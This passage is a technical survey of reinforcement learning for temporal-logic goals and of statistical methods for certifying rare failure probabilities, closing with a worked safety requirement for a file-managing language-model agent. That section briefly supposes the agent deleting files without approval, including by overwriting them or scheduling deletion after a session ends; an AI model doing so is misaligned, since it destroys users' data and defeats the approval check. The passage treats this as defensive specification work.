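Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions, under any policy, before a run settles into its long-term behaviour. The term d is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. In the example, f is 20 and d is 0.4, so any ζ above 0.98 is safe. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory.

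In practice, ζ can still be too low. Hahn and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each state, on a model with two paths. The first path has accepting transitions along the way but leads to a dead end. The second has accepting transitions only at its end, where they continue forever. At low ζ, the estimates for the two paths were too close to tell apart, so the program chose between them at random and satisfied the formula half the time. Raising ζ fixed this, but a high ζ makes rewards rare. With ζ = 0.9999, fewer than 1% of 80-step episodes reach the final state, even if every transition is accepting.

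A model checker confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the program had learned on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states. For 19 of the models, the best probability was 1, so these tests provide little evidence about how to choose ζ when success is uncertain.

### Two discount factors

Most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor γ, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a different factor, γ_B, in accepting states, where the system also receives a reward of 1 − γ_B. In all other states the reward is zero and the discount factor is γ. A run that visits an accepting state at every step has a total discounted reward of exactly 1.

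They prove that each policy's expected total approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. Waiting between visits then reduces the total by very little compared with the reward for a visit. The table shows the different rewards applied to the two policies above.

| Measure | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.5 |
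| Average reward, 1 per visit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Final state, any ζ below 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two factors, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Same factor in all states, 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Even the factors 0.99 and 0.99999, which Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, can give the wrong policy the higher total if visits to accepting states are far enough apart. If the steady policy visits an accepting state only once in 2,000 steps, its total falls to 0.34, below that of the gamble. Raising γ from 0.99999 to 0.9999999 brings the total back to 0.98.

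Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a grid of 20 cells. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise sideways. It had to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route from one corner led into an unsafe cell with probability 0.2, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a longer route that avoids unsafe cells with probability 1. The automaton for this task had four states. In a second task, the robot checks on a baby, returns to its charger and alerts an adult if the baby wakes. The automaton for that task had 47 states, which gave 940 product states with a grid of 20 cells.

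Hasanbeig and colleagues use an automaton with several sets of accepting states, and a run must visit every set infinitely often. The system receives a reward for visiting a set, but no further reward for that set until it has visited all the others. Hahn and co-authors published a counterexample to an earlier version of this method. Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that the counterexample does not account for the fact that their method trains in episodes and allows a discount factor of 1. This reply is not fully convincing, because Q-learning without discounting may settle on wrong values. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of a program that starts with every estimate at 1 and cannot lower any of them.

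### What a finite number of trials can guarantee

The designer must know f and d to be sure that ζ is high enough, but both depend on the unknown transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that no choice of reward or algorithm removes this difficulty.

Yang and colleagues call a formula learnable if some algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose satisfaction probability is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The number of samples the algorithm needs may depend on the tolerance, on δ and on the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. They prove that an LTL formula is learnable exactly when there is a fixed H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether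 the run satisfies the formula. For example, "safe for the next 100 steps" is learnable, but "always safe" and "eventually at the goal" are not.

Their argument uses an environment similar to this two-button machine. Pressing the first button leads to the goal with probability p, pressing the second leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The machine can never leave the goal or the trap. A policy that keeps pressing the first button eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the second never does.

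If p is 10⁻⁶, 100,000 trials will show no effect of either button about 90% of the time. The learner can then only guess, so it picks the wrong button in about 45% of cases. In general, the number of trials n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 5%, the designer needs 2.3 million trials for p = 10⁻⁶ and 2.3 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. Any number of trials fixed in advance will be too few if p is small enough. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help, because it still has to sample the rare transition.

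A deadline removes the difficulty. If the machine must reach the goal within 1,000 steps, even the right button succeeds with a probability of only about 0.001, so a wrong guess lowers the satisfaction probability by at most that much. The learner can ignore any transition too rare to matter before the deadline, but without a deadline the rare transition eventually determines the outcome of every run. The same reasoning applies to "never enter the trap", where it matters in practice because a system that learned the wrong button in 100,000 harmless trials would almost certainly be in the trap after 10 million steps of use.

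Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms, including one by Bozkurt and colleagues, on a two-action environment like this one, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. The theorem implies that a designer cannot tell from the number of training steps alone whether these algorithms have succeeded. It doesn't imply that they usually fail, because it concerns guarantees for every possible environment.

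### Ways around the impossibility

The simplest remedy is to write the requirement over a fixed number of steps, such as the number in one working day. In plain LTL, "safe for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 parts, but Yang and colleagues mention languages that can express such conditions more briefly.

Another remedy is to give the algorithm more information about the environment. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) add a parameter T, the recurrence time. A Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which, with high probability, a run has visited every state of such a group at least twice. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all policies that always take the same action in the same state.

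Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Until it has tried an action in a state often enough, it treats the action as leading straight to success. It repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps and updates the counts. It stops when the policy can no longer reach, within T steps, any action that hasn't been tried often enough. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/δ and the inverse of the tolerance. Because the algorithm learns a model, it can also use Rabin automata.

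For the two buttons with p = 10⁻⁶, T is about three million steps at a 95% level, so T reflects how hard the problem is. But the user has to supply T, and the guarantee doesn't hold if T is too low. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for users who know only the smallest positive transition probability. With ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, that bound is about 7 × 10¹¹ steps, far too large to use.

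A designer can also replace the LTL objective with one that depends less on the distant future. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if, for every tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. It also proves learnability for any objective that a program can compute to any accuracy. Both results cover the reward with two discount factors, as long as the factors stay fixed. With γ = 0.99999, the first 460,000 steps determine the score to within 0.01.

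Such a guarantee applies to the discounted score, which can be far from the satisfaction probability. With two buttons, p = 10⁻⁶ and the same γ, the right button scores only about 0.09, because reaching the goal usually takes so many steps, and the wrong button scores 0. An algorithm that guarantees a score within 0.1 of the best may therefore return the wrong button, which never satisfies the formula.

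Other researchers translate LTL into an undiscounted average reward per step, so the designer no longer has to choose a discount factor close enough to 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites several such methods, including a translation that preserves optimal policies. But Yang and colleagues note that learning an average reward, like learning an LTL objective, has no finite-sample guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

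An algorithm can also report how good its policy is instead of guaranteeing a tolerance in advance. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Pranav Ashok and co-authors that runs for a chosen time, then returns a policy and a bound on how far it is from optimal. In a hard environment this bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy, but the user then knows that training has not established anything.

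### Deep reinforcement learning

A table of estimates works for 940 product states but not for a robot arm with continuous positions and speeds. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the environment's state and the automaton's state as inputs. In DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate published in 2025, a single network learns to follow short sequences of conditions to reach or avoid. Given a new formula, DeepLTL searches the formula's automaton for a path to a cycle through an accepting state and passes the conditions on that path to the network. The network can therefore attempt formulas it was not trained on.

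For STL, many researchers have used robustness as the reward, but the policy with the highest average robustness is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula. For example, a policy with robustness 1.5 in 60% of runs and −0.1 in the rest averages 0.86 but violates the formula in 40% of runs, while a policy with robustness 0.5 in every run has a lower average but always satisfies the formula. Robustness also depends on the history of the run, which the current state doesn't show.

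*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses an automaton with a clock. For a requirement such as "after leaving the target region, return within one second", the program starts a new clock each time the robot leaves. It keeps a list of the running clocks and their automaton states, which the network receives as input. The reward depends on how much of the list is in accepting states. A robot near the boundary of a region counts as partly inside it, which encourages the robot to keep a margin. The list has a fixed length, and the program treats a new entry that doesn't fit as a failure.

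They tested this on five simulated machines: a cart that balances a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. For each machine, the formula concerned one horizontal position, x. The easier task was to move x above 3 and then below −3, while always keeping it between −6 and 6. The harder task also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of every visit to either target. For comparison, they used robustness as the reward to train networks that received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and a recurrent network, which has its own memory.

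On the easier task, the new method quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate and did better than the other networks on every robot except one arm, where they were competitive. On the harder task, the other networks did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near 100%. A version that recorded only whether the robot was inside or outside a region had almost the same satisfaction rates but usually lower robustness.

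The comparison doesn't show whether the memory or the reward made the difference, because the other networks lacked both. Lack of information does not fully explain the difference, since 500 positions cover a complete episode. Bozkurt and colleagues smoothed the curves with a filter that takes the highest nearby value, so the plotted results look somewhat better than the measurements. Each measurement used 100 episodes, so even a perfect score does not rule out a failure probability of 2%.

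The theory contributes little to these results. The paper proves that a policy with an expected total reward of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but no policy can reach that total here, because a machine doesn't receive the full reward until it has visited both targets. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99 in all states, as in the last row of the table above, where the gambling policy wins. This probably did little harm in these tasks, because finishing early and staying safe increase both the reward and the satisfaction probability. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so "always" only had to hold for that long and the impossibility result does not apply. A designer still has to measure the trained network's failure probability on fresh runs.

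### Meeting a threshold at the lowest cost

The policy with the highest satisfaction probability may be useless. If the only requirement is never to enter an occupied conference room, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies it perfectly. A probabilistic requirement usually sets a threshold, and any policy that meets it is acceptable. The designer can then choose the cheapest one:

minimise the expected cost, subject to P(φ) ≥ 1 − ε.

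Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route in 10 minutes, which satisfies its formula with probability 0.97, or a careful route in 20 minutes, which satisfies it with probability 0.999. The required probability is 0.99. Maximising satisfaction selects the careful route every time. But if the robot chooses the careful route at random on 69% of trips, it meets the threshold with an average of 16.9 minutes. (Maximising satisfaction is still a useful first step, because it shows whether any policy meets the threshold.)

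If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can solve the constrained problem on the product MDP. Its variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. For every state, expected arrivals must equal expected departures. The cost and the probability of reaching a region where the system can satisfy the formula forever are both linear in these variables.

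When the probabilities are unknown, the usual approach is Lagrangian relaxation, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each violation. Training raises λ while the measured violation rate is above ε and lowers it while the rate is below ε. Junya Ikemoto and Toshimitsu Ushio applied this method to deep reinforcement learning with STL constraints in 2022.

In the delivery example, the two routes have the same objective value when λ is about 345 minutes. The fast route is optimal below that value and the careful route above it. Training may therefore alternate between the two, so the average over many training rounds can meet the threshold even if the final network takes the fast route and violates it. The designer can keep both policies and choose between them at random before each trip. This meets a limit on the average risk across all trips but not the same limit on each trip, because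 each fast trip has a 3% risk of failure.

A threshold also makes errors in the learned score more serious. Finding the best policy only requires ranking the policies correctly, but checking a threshold requires an accurate score. The score of Hahn and colleagues is never below the satisfaction probability and can be well above it. With ζ = 0.99, policy B scores 0.59 although its satisfaction probability is 0.5, so it would wrongly pass a threshold of 0.55. The score with two discount factors can also be too low, as it was for the steady policy with one visit in 2,000 steps. Using that score in the constraint would reject a policy that always satisfies the formula.

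## Showing that the bound holds: failure probability and confidence

The designer has to measure a trained policy's failure probability on fresh runs, because a high reward score does not prove that the policy meets its threshold. A finite number of runs can mislead, so the guarantee has two levels. A system that passes the test procedure is certified to fail with probability at most ε, and the procedure has probability at most δ of passing a system that fails more often than ε.

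### Runs without a failure

Suppose a tester runs the system n times, independently and under the reference distribution, and passes it only if no run fails. A system with failure probability p passes with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^n, so the tester needs (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

| Limit ε | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
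|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra runs, because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies the number of runs by less than five, whereas reducing ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many runs.

Good systems also often fail the test. With 2,995 runs, a system whose failure probability is half the limit of 10⁻³ passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its failure probability would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit. A tester can help good systems pass more often by allowing some failures and adding runs. About 4,740 runs with at most one failure give the same 95% confidence, as do about 17,000 runs with at most ten. The system at half the limit passes the 17,000-run test about three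 quarters of the time.

Ladkin and Littlewood add the condition that the tester must detect every failure. If an automatic judge catches 80% of failures at random, a test with no recorded failures bounds only the rate of detected failures, and the tester needs 25% more runs to compensate. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal it.

### Statistical model checking

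Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a temporal-logic formula from simulated runs instead of solving equations over all states. It therefore works for models too large for a program like PRISM to store. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the statistical methods that statistical model checkers use.

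They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the largest failure probability p at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed is at least δ. Three failures in 10,000 runs give an upper limit of about 0.078% at δ = 5%. With no failures, the method reduces to the rule above.

Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, however low that rate is. For the same three failures, it gives an upper limit of 1.25%, 16 times the Clopper–Pearson limit. The difference is smaller for probabilities near one half. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson.

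The normal-approximation interval in many textbooks is unsafe for rare failures. If no run fails, its width is zero, which would imply that the system never fails. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten tools used a sound method when the user asked for a given precision. They also tested the normal interval on a model in which a rare, large reward determines the average. With 500 runs, the supposed 95% interval contained the true average only 39% of the time, which is also the chance that 500 runs include a one-in-a-thousand event.

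If the tester only needs a yes or a no, the sequential probability ratio test can often stop early. Suppose the limit on the failure probability is 10⁻³. The tester compares this value with a lower one, say 5 × 10⁻⁴, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. After each run, the test updates the ratio of the probabilities of the results so far under the two values. It passes the system after about 5,900 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 1,390 runs to that number. It rejects the system if five failures occur within the first 1,000 runs. If the true failure probability lies between the two values, in the indifference region, the test may give either answer. Placing this whole region below the limit, as here, ensures that a system above the limit passes only about 5% of the time.

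### Testing again

Extending a test after seeing its result weakens the guarantee. Suppose a system fails once in the planned 2,995 runs, and the tester continues to 4,742 runs because one failure is allowed in that many runs. Each test alone has a δ of 5%, but a system whose failure probability is just above the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing one or the other.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this error in most published methods for checking MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. These methods collect samples, compute intervals, and collect more samples if the intervals are too wide, but they use the full δ in every round. Because the data determine when sampling stops, a guarantee for a sample size fixed in advance does not cover the final interval. One earlier method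 avoided the error by dividing δ among the rounds. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which give an interval for each sample size such that all the intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Combined with a more direct way of bounding the values, their method needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best implementation.

When a developer fixes a system and tests it again, δ has to cover every version tested. Suppose a developer keeps producing versions that are slightly worse than the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 51%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time. For a limit of 10⁻³, each version then needs only 693 more runs than the last, but it needs a complete set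 of new runs.

### The scenario approach

So far the system was fixed before the test, but sometimes the designer uses the samples to choose the design. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot records n sideways deviations and sets the safety margin equal to the largest. Testing the margin on the same records would be pointless because none of them can exceed it, but the designer can still bound the probability that a new deviation will. That probability is above ε only if all n recorded deviations fell below the level that a deviation exceeds with probability ε, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)^n. So 2,995 records again give a limit of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

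The scenario approach extends this to designs with several variables. The designer samples n scenarios, such as disturbances, and finds the cheapest design that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the design has d variables and V is the probability that it violates the constraints in a new scenario, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in n runs of a system with failure probability ε. A design with d variables therefore needs as many scenarios as a test that allows d − 1 failures. At ε = 10⁻³ and δ = 5%, it needs about 15,700 scenarios for ten variables and 117,000 for a hundred. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out that the number of scenarios still grows slowly as δ shrinks. With ten variables, reducing δ from 5% to one in a million only about doubles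 the number.

The bound holds for any distribution. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the conditions: the samples are independent, the problem is convex in the design variables for each scenario, and a unique solution exists for every possible set of samples. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, note that the original chance-constrained problem need not be convex, and that the bound is tight for a single chance constraint.

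Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem does not cover it. The designer can instead set aside fresh runs and apply the ordinary test, in which the number of parameters doesn't matter. Krasowski and colleagues tested their tubes this way.

### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction also chooses a margin from data, but its basic guarantee is weaker than it looks. In the split version, the designer trains a predictor on part of the data and measures its errors on the rest, the calibration set. The margin is the k-th largest of the n calibration errors, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that the next error exceeds the margin with probability at most ε if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely.

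This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new examples. Suppose a designer has 999 calibration errors, wants ε = 10⁻³, and sets the margin to the largest error. On average, a new error exceeds this margin with probability one in a thousand. But the designer has only one calibration set, and for 37% of calibration sets of this size, the probability is higher than one in a thousand. To be 95% sure that the margin meets the limit, the designer needs 2,995 calibration errors, as before.

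According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution if no two errors are equal, so a designer can calculate the extra allowance exactly. For example, 99 calibration errors and ε = 10% give a margin whose true error rate is above 15% about one time in twenty. Vovk also gives a simpler bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the error rate for the calibration set at hand is at most

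ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Krasowski and colleagues decided against conformal methods for their tubes because the existing ones generally guarantee only the average.

Vovk proves that, without further assumptions, the guarantee cannot be extended to every individual situation in any useful form. If situations vary continuously, a method that predicts a number and meets the limit in every situation must give an infinitely wide margin with probability at least 1 − ε. A designer can set separate margins for a few categories, each with its own calibration data.

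### Reading ε and δ correctly

δ is the chance that a bad system passes the test, not the chance that a system that has passed is bad. The calculation therefore doesn't support Ladkin and Littlewood's description of 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems to the 2,995-run test, 900 with a failure probability just above 10⁻³ and 100 with one of 10⁻⁵. About 45 of the bad systems and 97 of the good ones pass, so 32% of the systems that pass are bad. If nearly all the submitted systems were good, that share would be far below 5%. Estimating the chance that a particular system meets the requirement therefore requires some belief about how good it was likely to be before the test.

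A certificate can also look stronger than it is when ε is much smaller than δ. Suppose a procedure chooses a design from data and guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that its failure probability is at most ε. With probability up to δ the guarantee is wrong, and the design may then fail every time. The chance that the next use fails, averaged over the data the designer might have collected, is therefore only known to be at most about ε + δ. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.05, that bound is about 5%. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁹ as well reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and takes about seven times as many runs.

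Someone who knows the test procedure can often derive a tighter bound than ε + δ. If a system that fails each run with probability p must complete n runs without a failure, the chance that it passes and then fails the next run is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most about 1/(2.7n). A system that fails every time could not have passed. But a regulator who receives only ε and δ cannot assume that, when the bound is wrong, the true failure probability is only slightly above ε.

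### The limits of testing for very small probabilities

For systems that operate continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻ˣ per hour takes about 3 × 10ˣ hours of operation without a failure.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | One machine | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 30 hours |
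| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion. As Littlewood later summarised one of their results, a system that has worked for t hours without a failure has only a 50:50 chance of working for another t hours. This follows if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, because the chance of surviving s more hours is then t/(t + s).

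A developer can easily copy a learned policy into a million simulators, which reduces 3 × 10⁹ hours to 3,000 hours per copy. But the result then applies to the simulator's distribution, and a small difference from real use is enough to invalidate a claim of 10⁻⁹. Fast testing works better for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing for their flight requirement would take 1.3 years.

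Extrapolating from a series of bug fixes does not help either. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes, and assumed the trend would continue. To meet the flight requirement, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Removing one such fault hardly changes the failure rate, but a system may contain many.

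Regulators have sometimes responded by accepting a weaker reliability claim. The original requirement for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was at most one failure per 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a new analysis of the whole plant showed that this was enough. After licensing, engineers ran the roughly 46,000 tests needed to support the original figure at 99% confidence.

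This limit applies to what anyone can show before release, not to how reliable a system can be. Littlewood notes that some systems have proved that reliable in long use.

### Rare-event simulation

In a simulator, testers can produce rare failures more often than they occur in ordinary use. They can oversample the failures and reweight the results to correct for it, as with the file agent's deletions. They can also use splitting, which divides the path to failure into stages and restarts many runs from each stage the system reaches.

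Suppose a failure of probability 10⁻⁹ has nine stages, and the system passes from each to the next with probability 0.1. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate has a relative error of about 28%. Ordinary simulation would need 12 billion runs for the same precision. (Budde and colleagues recommend considering relative error for rare events, since an answer like "within 0.01" says nothing about a probability of 10⁻⁹.)

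The method is fast because it uses knowledge of how the system fails. If a robot usually crashes after drifting slowly towards a wall, distance from the wall is a good way to define the stages. If it can also crash because its network suddenly misclassifies a sign, the restarted runs may never include that failure, and the estimate will be too low without any warning. Even a perfect estimate applies only to the simulator, whose designers may have had no data on events this rare.

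### Adding earlier evidence

A tester usually has some beliefs about a system before testing it. Statisticians call these beliefs the prior and combine them with the test results to get the posterior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that using a complete prior can be dangerous after few or no failures, because the answer then depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

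Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who states only that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most 10⁻³, and an assessor is 90% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% just above 10⁻³. Each successful run shifts the odds towards the lower value. After 830 runs without a failure, the odds have risen from 9:1 to 19:1, so the assessor is 95% confident that the system meets the requirement. Without a prior, this would take 2,995 runs. But an assessor who starts with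 only 50% confidence in the 10⁻⁴ bound needs 3,270. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method can make testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high.

For a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the reduction in testing doesn't help much. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still needs 830 million hours of testing, and would have to explain where the 90% came from. The test is short only if prior confidence is already close to 95%, and in that case it adds very little.

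Earlier evidence is more useful for deciding how fast to expand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys vehicles in stages and uses safe operation so far to bound the risk in the next stage. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet with a million failure-free hours about a 5% chance of a failure in the next 50,000 hours. The paper also cites methods that carry evidence over from an older software version, provided the assessor can justify assuming that the update is an improvement.

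### Redundancy

Several moderately reliable programs might together form a very reliable one. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that vote once per second, each wrong with probability 10⁻⁶ per vote. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on the same vote about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

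Independence itself cannot be tested at this level. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and pairs of versions fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour, hundreds of times as often as independence implies. A century of testing would still most likely show no joint failure. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint errors were far more common than independence predicts. Littlewood explains that programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs even when the people who wrote them never communicated, much as the camera and radar tend to fail together in bad weather.

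Littlewood proposes a more plausible argument for a complex system with a simple backup. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and experts put the probability that the backup contains any fault at 1%. To be cautious, assume that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. If a fault in the backup doesn't make failures of the main system more likely, both fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. For a learned system, the backup could be a small program that blocks dangerous actions and is simple enough for engineers to verify completely. The 1% figure is still a judgement about a proof and its specification, since it wasn't measured by testing.

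### Proofs in a model

A proof can establish a very small probability without observing any failures, if a model of the system exists. For systems with continuous states, one method is a stochastic barrier certificate. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare several kinds. The basic kind is a function h of the state with these properties:

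- h is never negative;
- h is at least 1 in every unsafe state;
- from every safe state, the average value of h after one step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of h. This is because the average of h cannot rise above its starting value before the system leaves the safe set, and h is at least 1 whenever a run becomes unsafe.

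Suppose a vehicle's deviation from its path goes up by one unit with probability 0.1 at each step and down by one with probability 0.9. The run ends safely at 0 and in a crash at 10. The function h(x) = 9^(x−10) has all three properties, and its average stays the same from step to step. A vehicle that starts at 1 therefore crashes with probability at most 9⁻⁹, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹.

For real systems, researchers have to search for h. Cao and colleagues point out that the conditions are convex in h, so a solver can find h efficiently for systems with polynomial equations. Other researchers train a neural network as a candidate for h and then check whether it meets the conditions. The basic certificate gives no useful bound over unlimited time if normally distributed noise will eventually push the system out of a bounded safe set. For such systems, Cao and colleagues discuss certificates for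 reaching a target before leaving the safe set, since the probability of doing so can still be high. Certificates for a fixed number of steps let the average of h rise a little at each step.

The result depends on the model. If the deviation goes up with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the vehicle crashes over 1,000 times as often. The designer can measure this probability fairly easily, because upward steps are common. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 104,000 recorded steps are enough to show that the true probability is at most 0.01 above the observed rate, even with δ = 10⁻⁹. If the observed rate is 0.1, the certificate then gives a crash probability of at most about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Testing that limit directly would take over 400 million runs, even at only 95% confidence.

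The saving comes from assumptions that the 104,000 steps do not test, for example that the deviation never changes by more than one unit at a time. Suppose the vehicle jumps straight to a crash once in a million steps. Its crash probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 200 times the certified bound, and there is a 90% chance that the recorded steps include no such jump.

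## A worked requirement for a language-model agent

Suppose a company offers a language-model agent that manages customers' files. The agent must not delete data before the user approves, and the company wants the failure probability to be at most 10⁻⁵ per session.

### Filling in the five parts

An obvious first attempt in LTL is "no deletion until approval", which is wrong in two ways. "Until" requires the approval to come eventually, so a session in which the agent only searches for files would count as a violation. And once the user has approved the deletion of one draft, the formula allows the agent to delete everything else. The designer can fix both problems by labelling a deletion "unapproved" unless an earlier message from the user covers that file, and then writing

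P≤0.00001 [eventually unapproved deletion].

The difficulty now is deciding when the label applies. Replacing a file with an empty one destroys the data as completely as deleting it, and an agent can write a script that deletes the file an hour after the session ends. A request to "tidy up this folder" may or may not count as approval.

Letting a language model write the formula unchecked would be risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A person should at least try the formula on a few example sessions, including one with no deletions and one with two.

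| Part | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Forbidden event | The agent deletes or overwrites a file, or schedules this, when no earlier message from the user covers the file |
| Unit of exposure | One session, which ends after an hour without activity |
| Reference distribution | This month's sessions on the company's product, with the present model, instructions and tools |
| Threshold | Failure probability at most 10⁻⁵ |
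| Confidence | Test procedure errs with probability at most 5% |

The failure probability per session also depends on how the company defines a session. If it ended sessions after ten minutes of inactivity, it would count more sessions for the same work, so the probability would fall even though the agent deleted just as many files.

### What the limit permits and how to support it

At two million sessions a day, the limit permits an average of 20 violations a day, or 7,300 a year. If sessions are independent, an agent exactly at the limit will have between 12 and 29 violations on about 96% of days. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on backups. If the company can restore 99% of the files, and each violation affects one file, customers permanently lose a file about once every five days.

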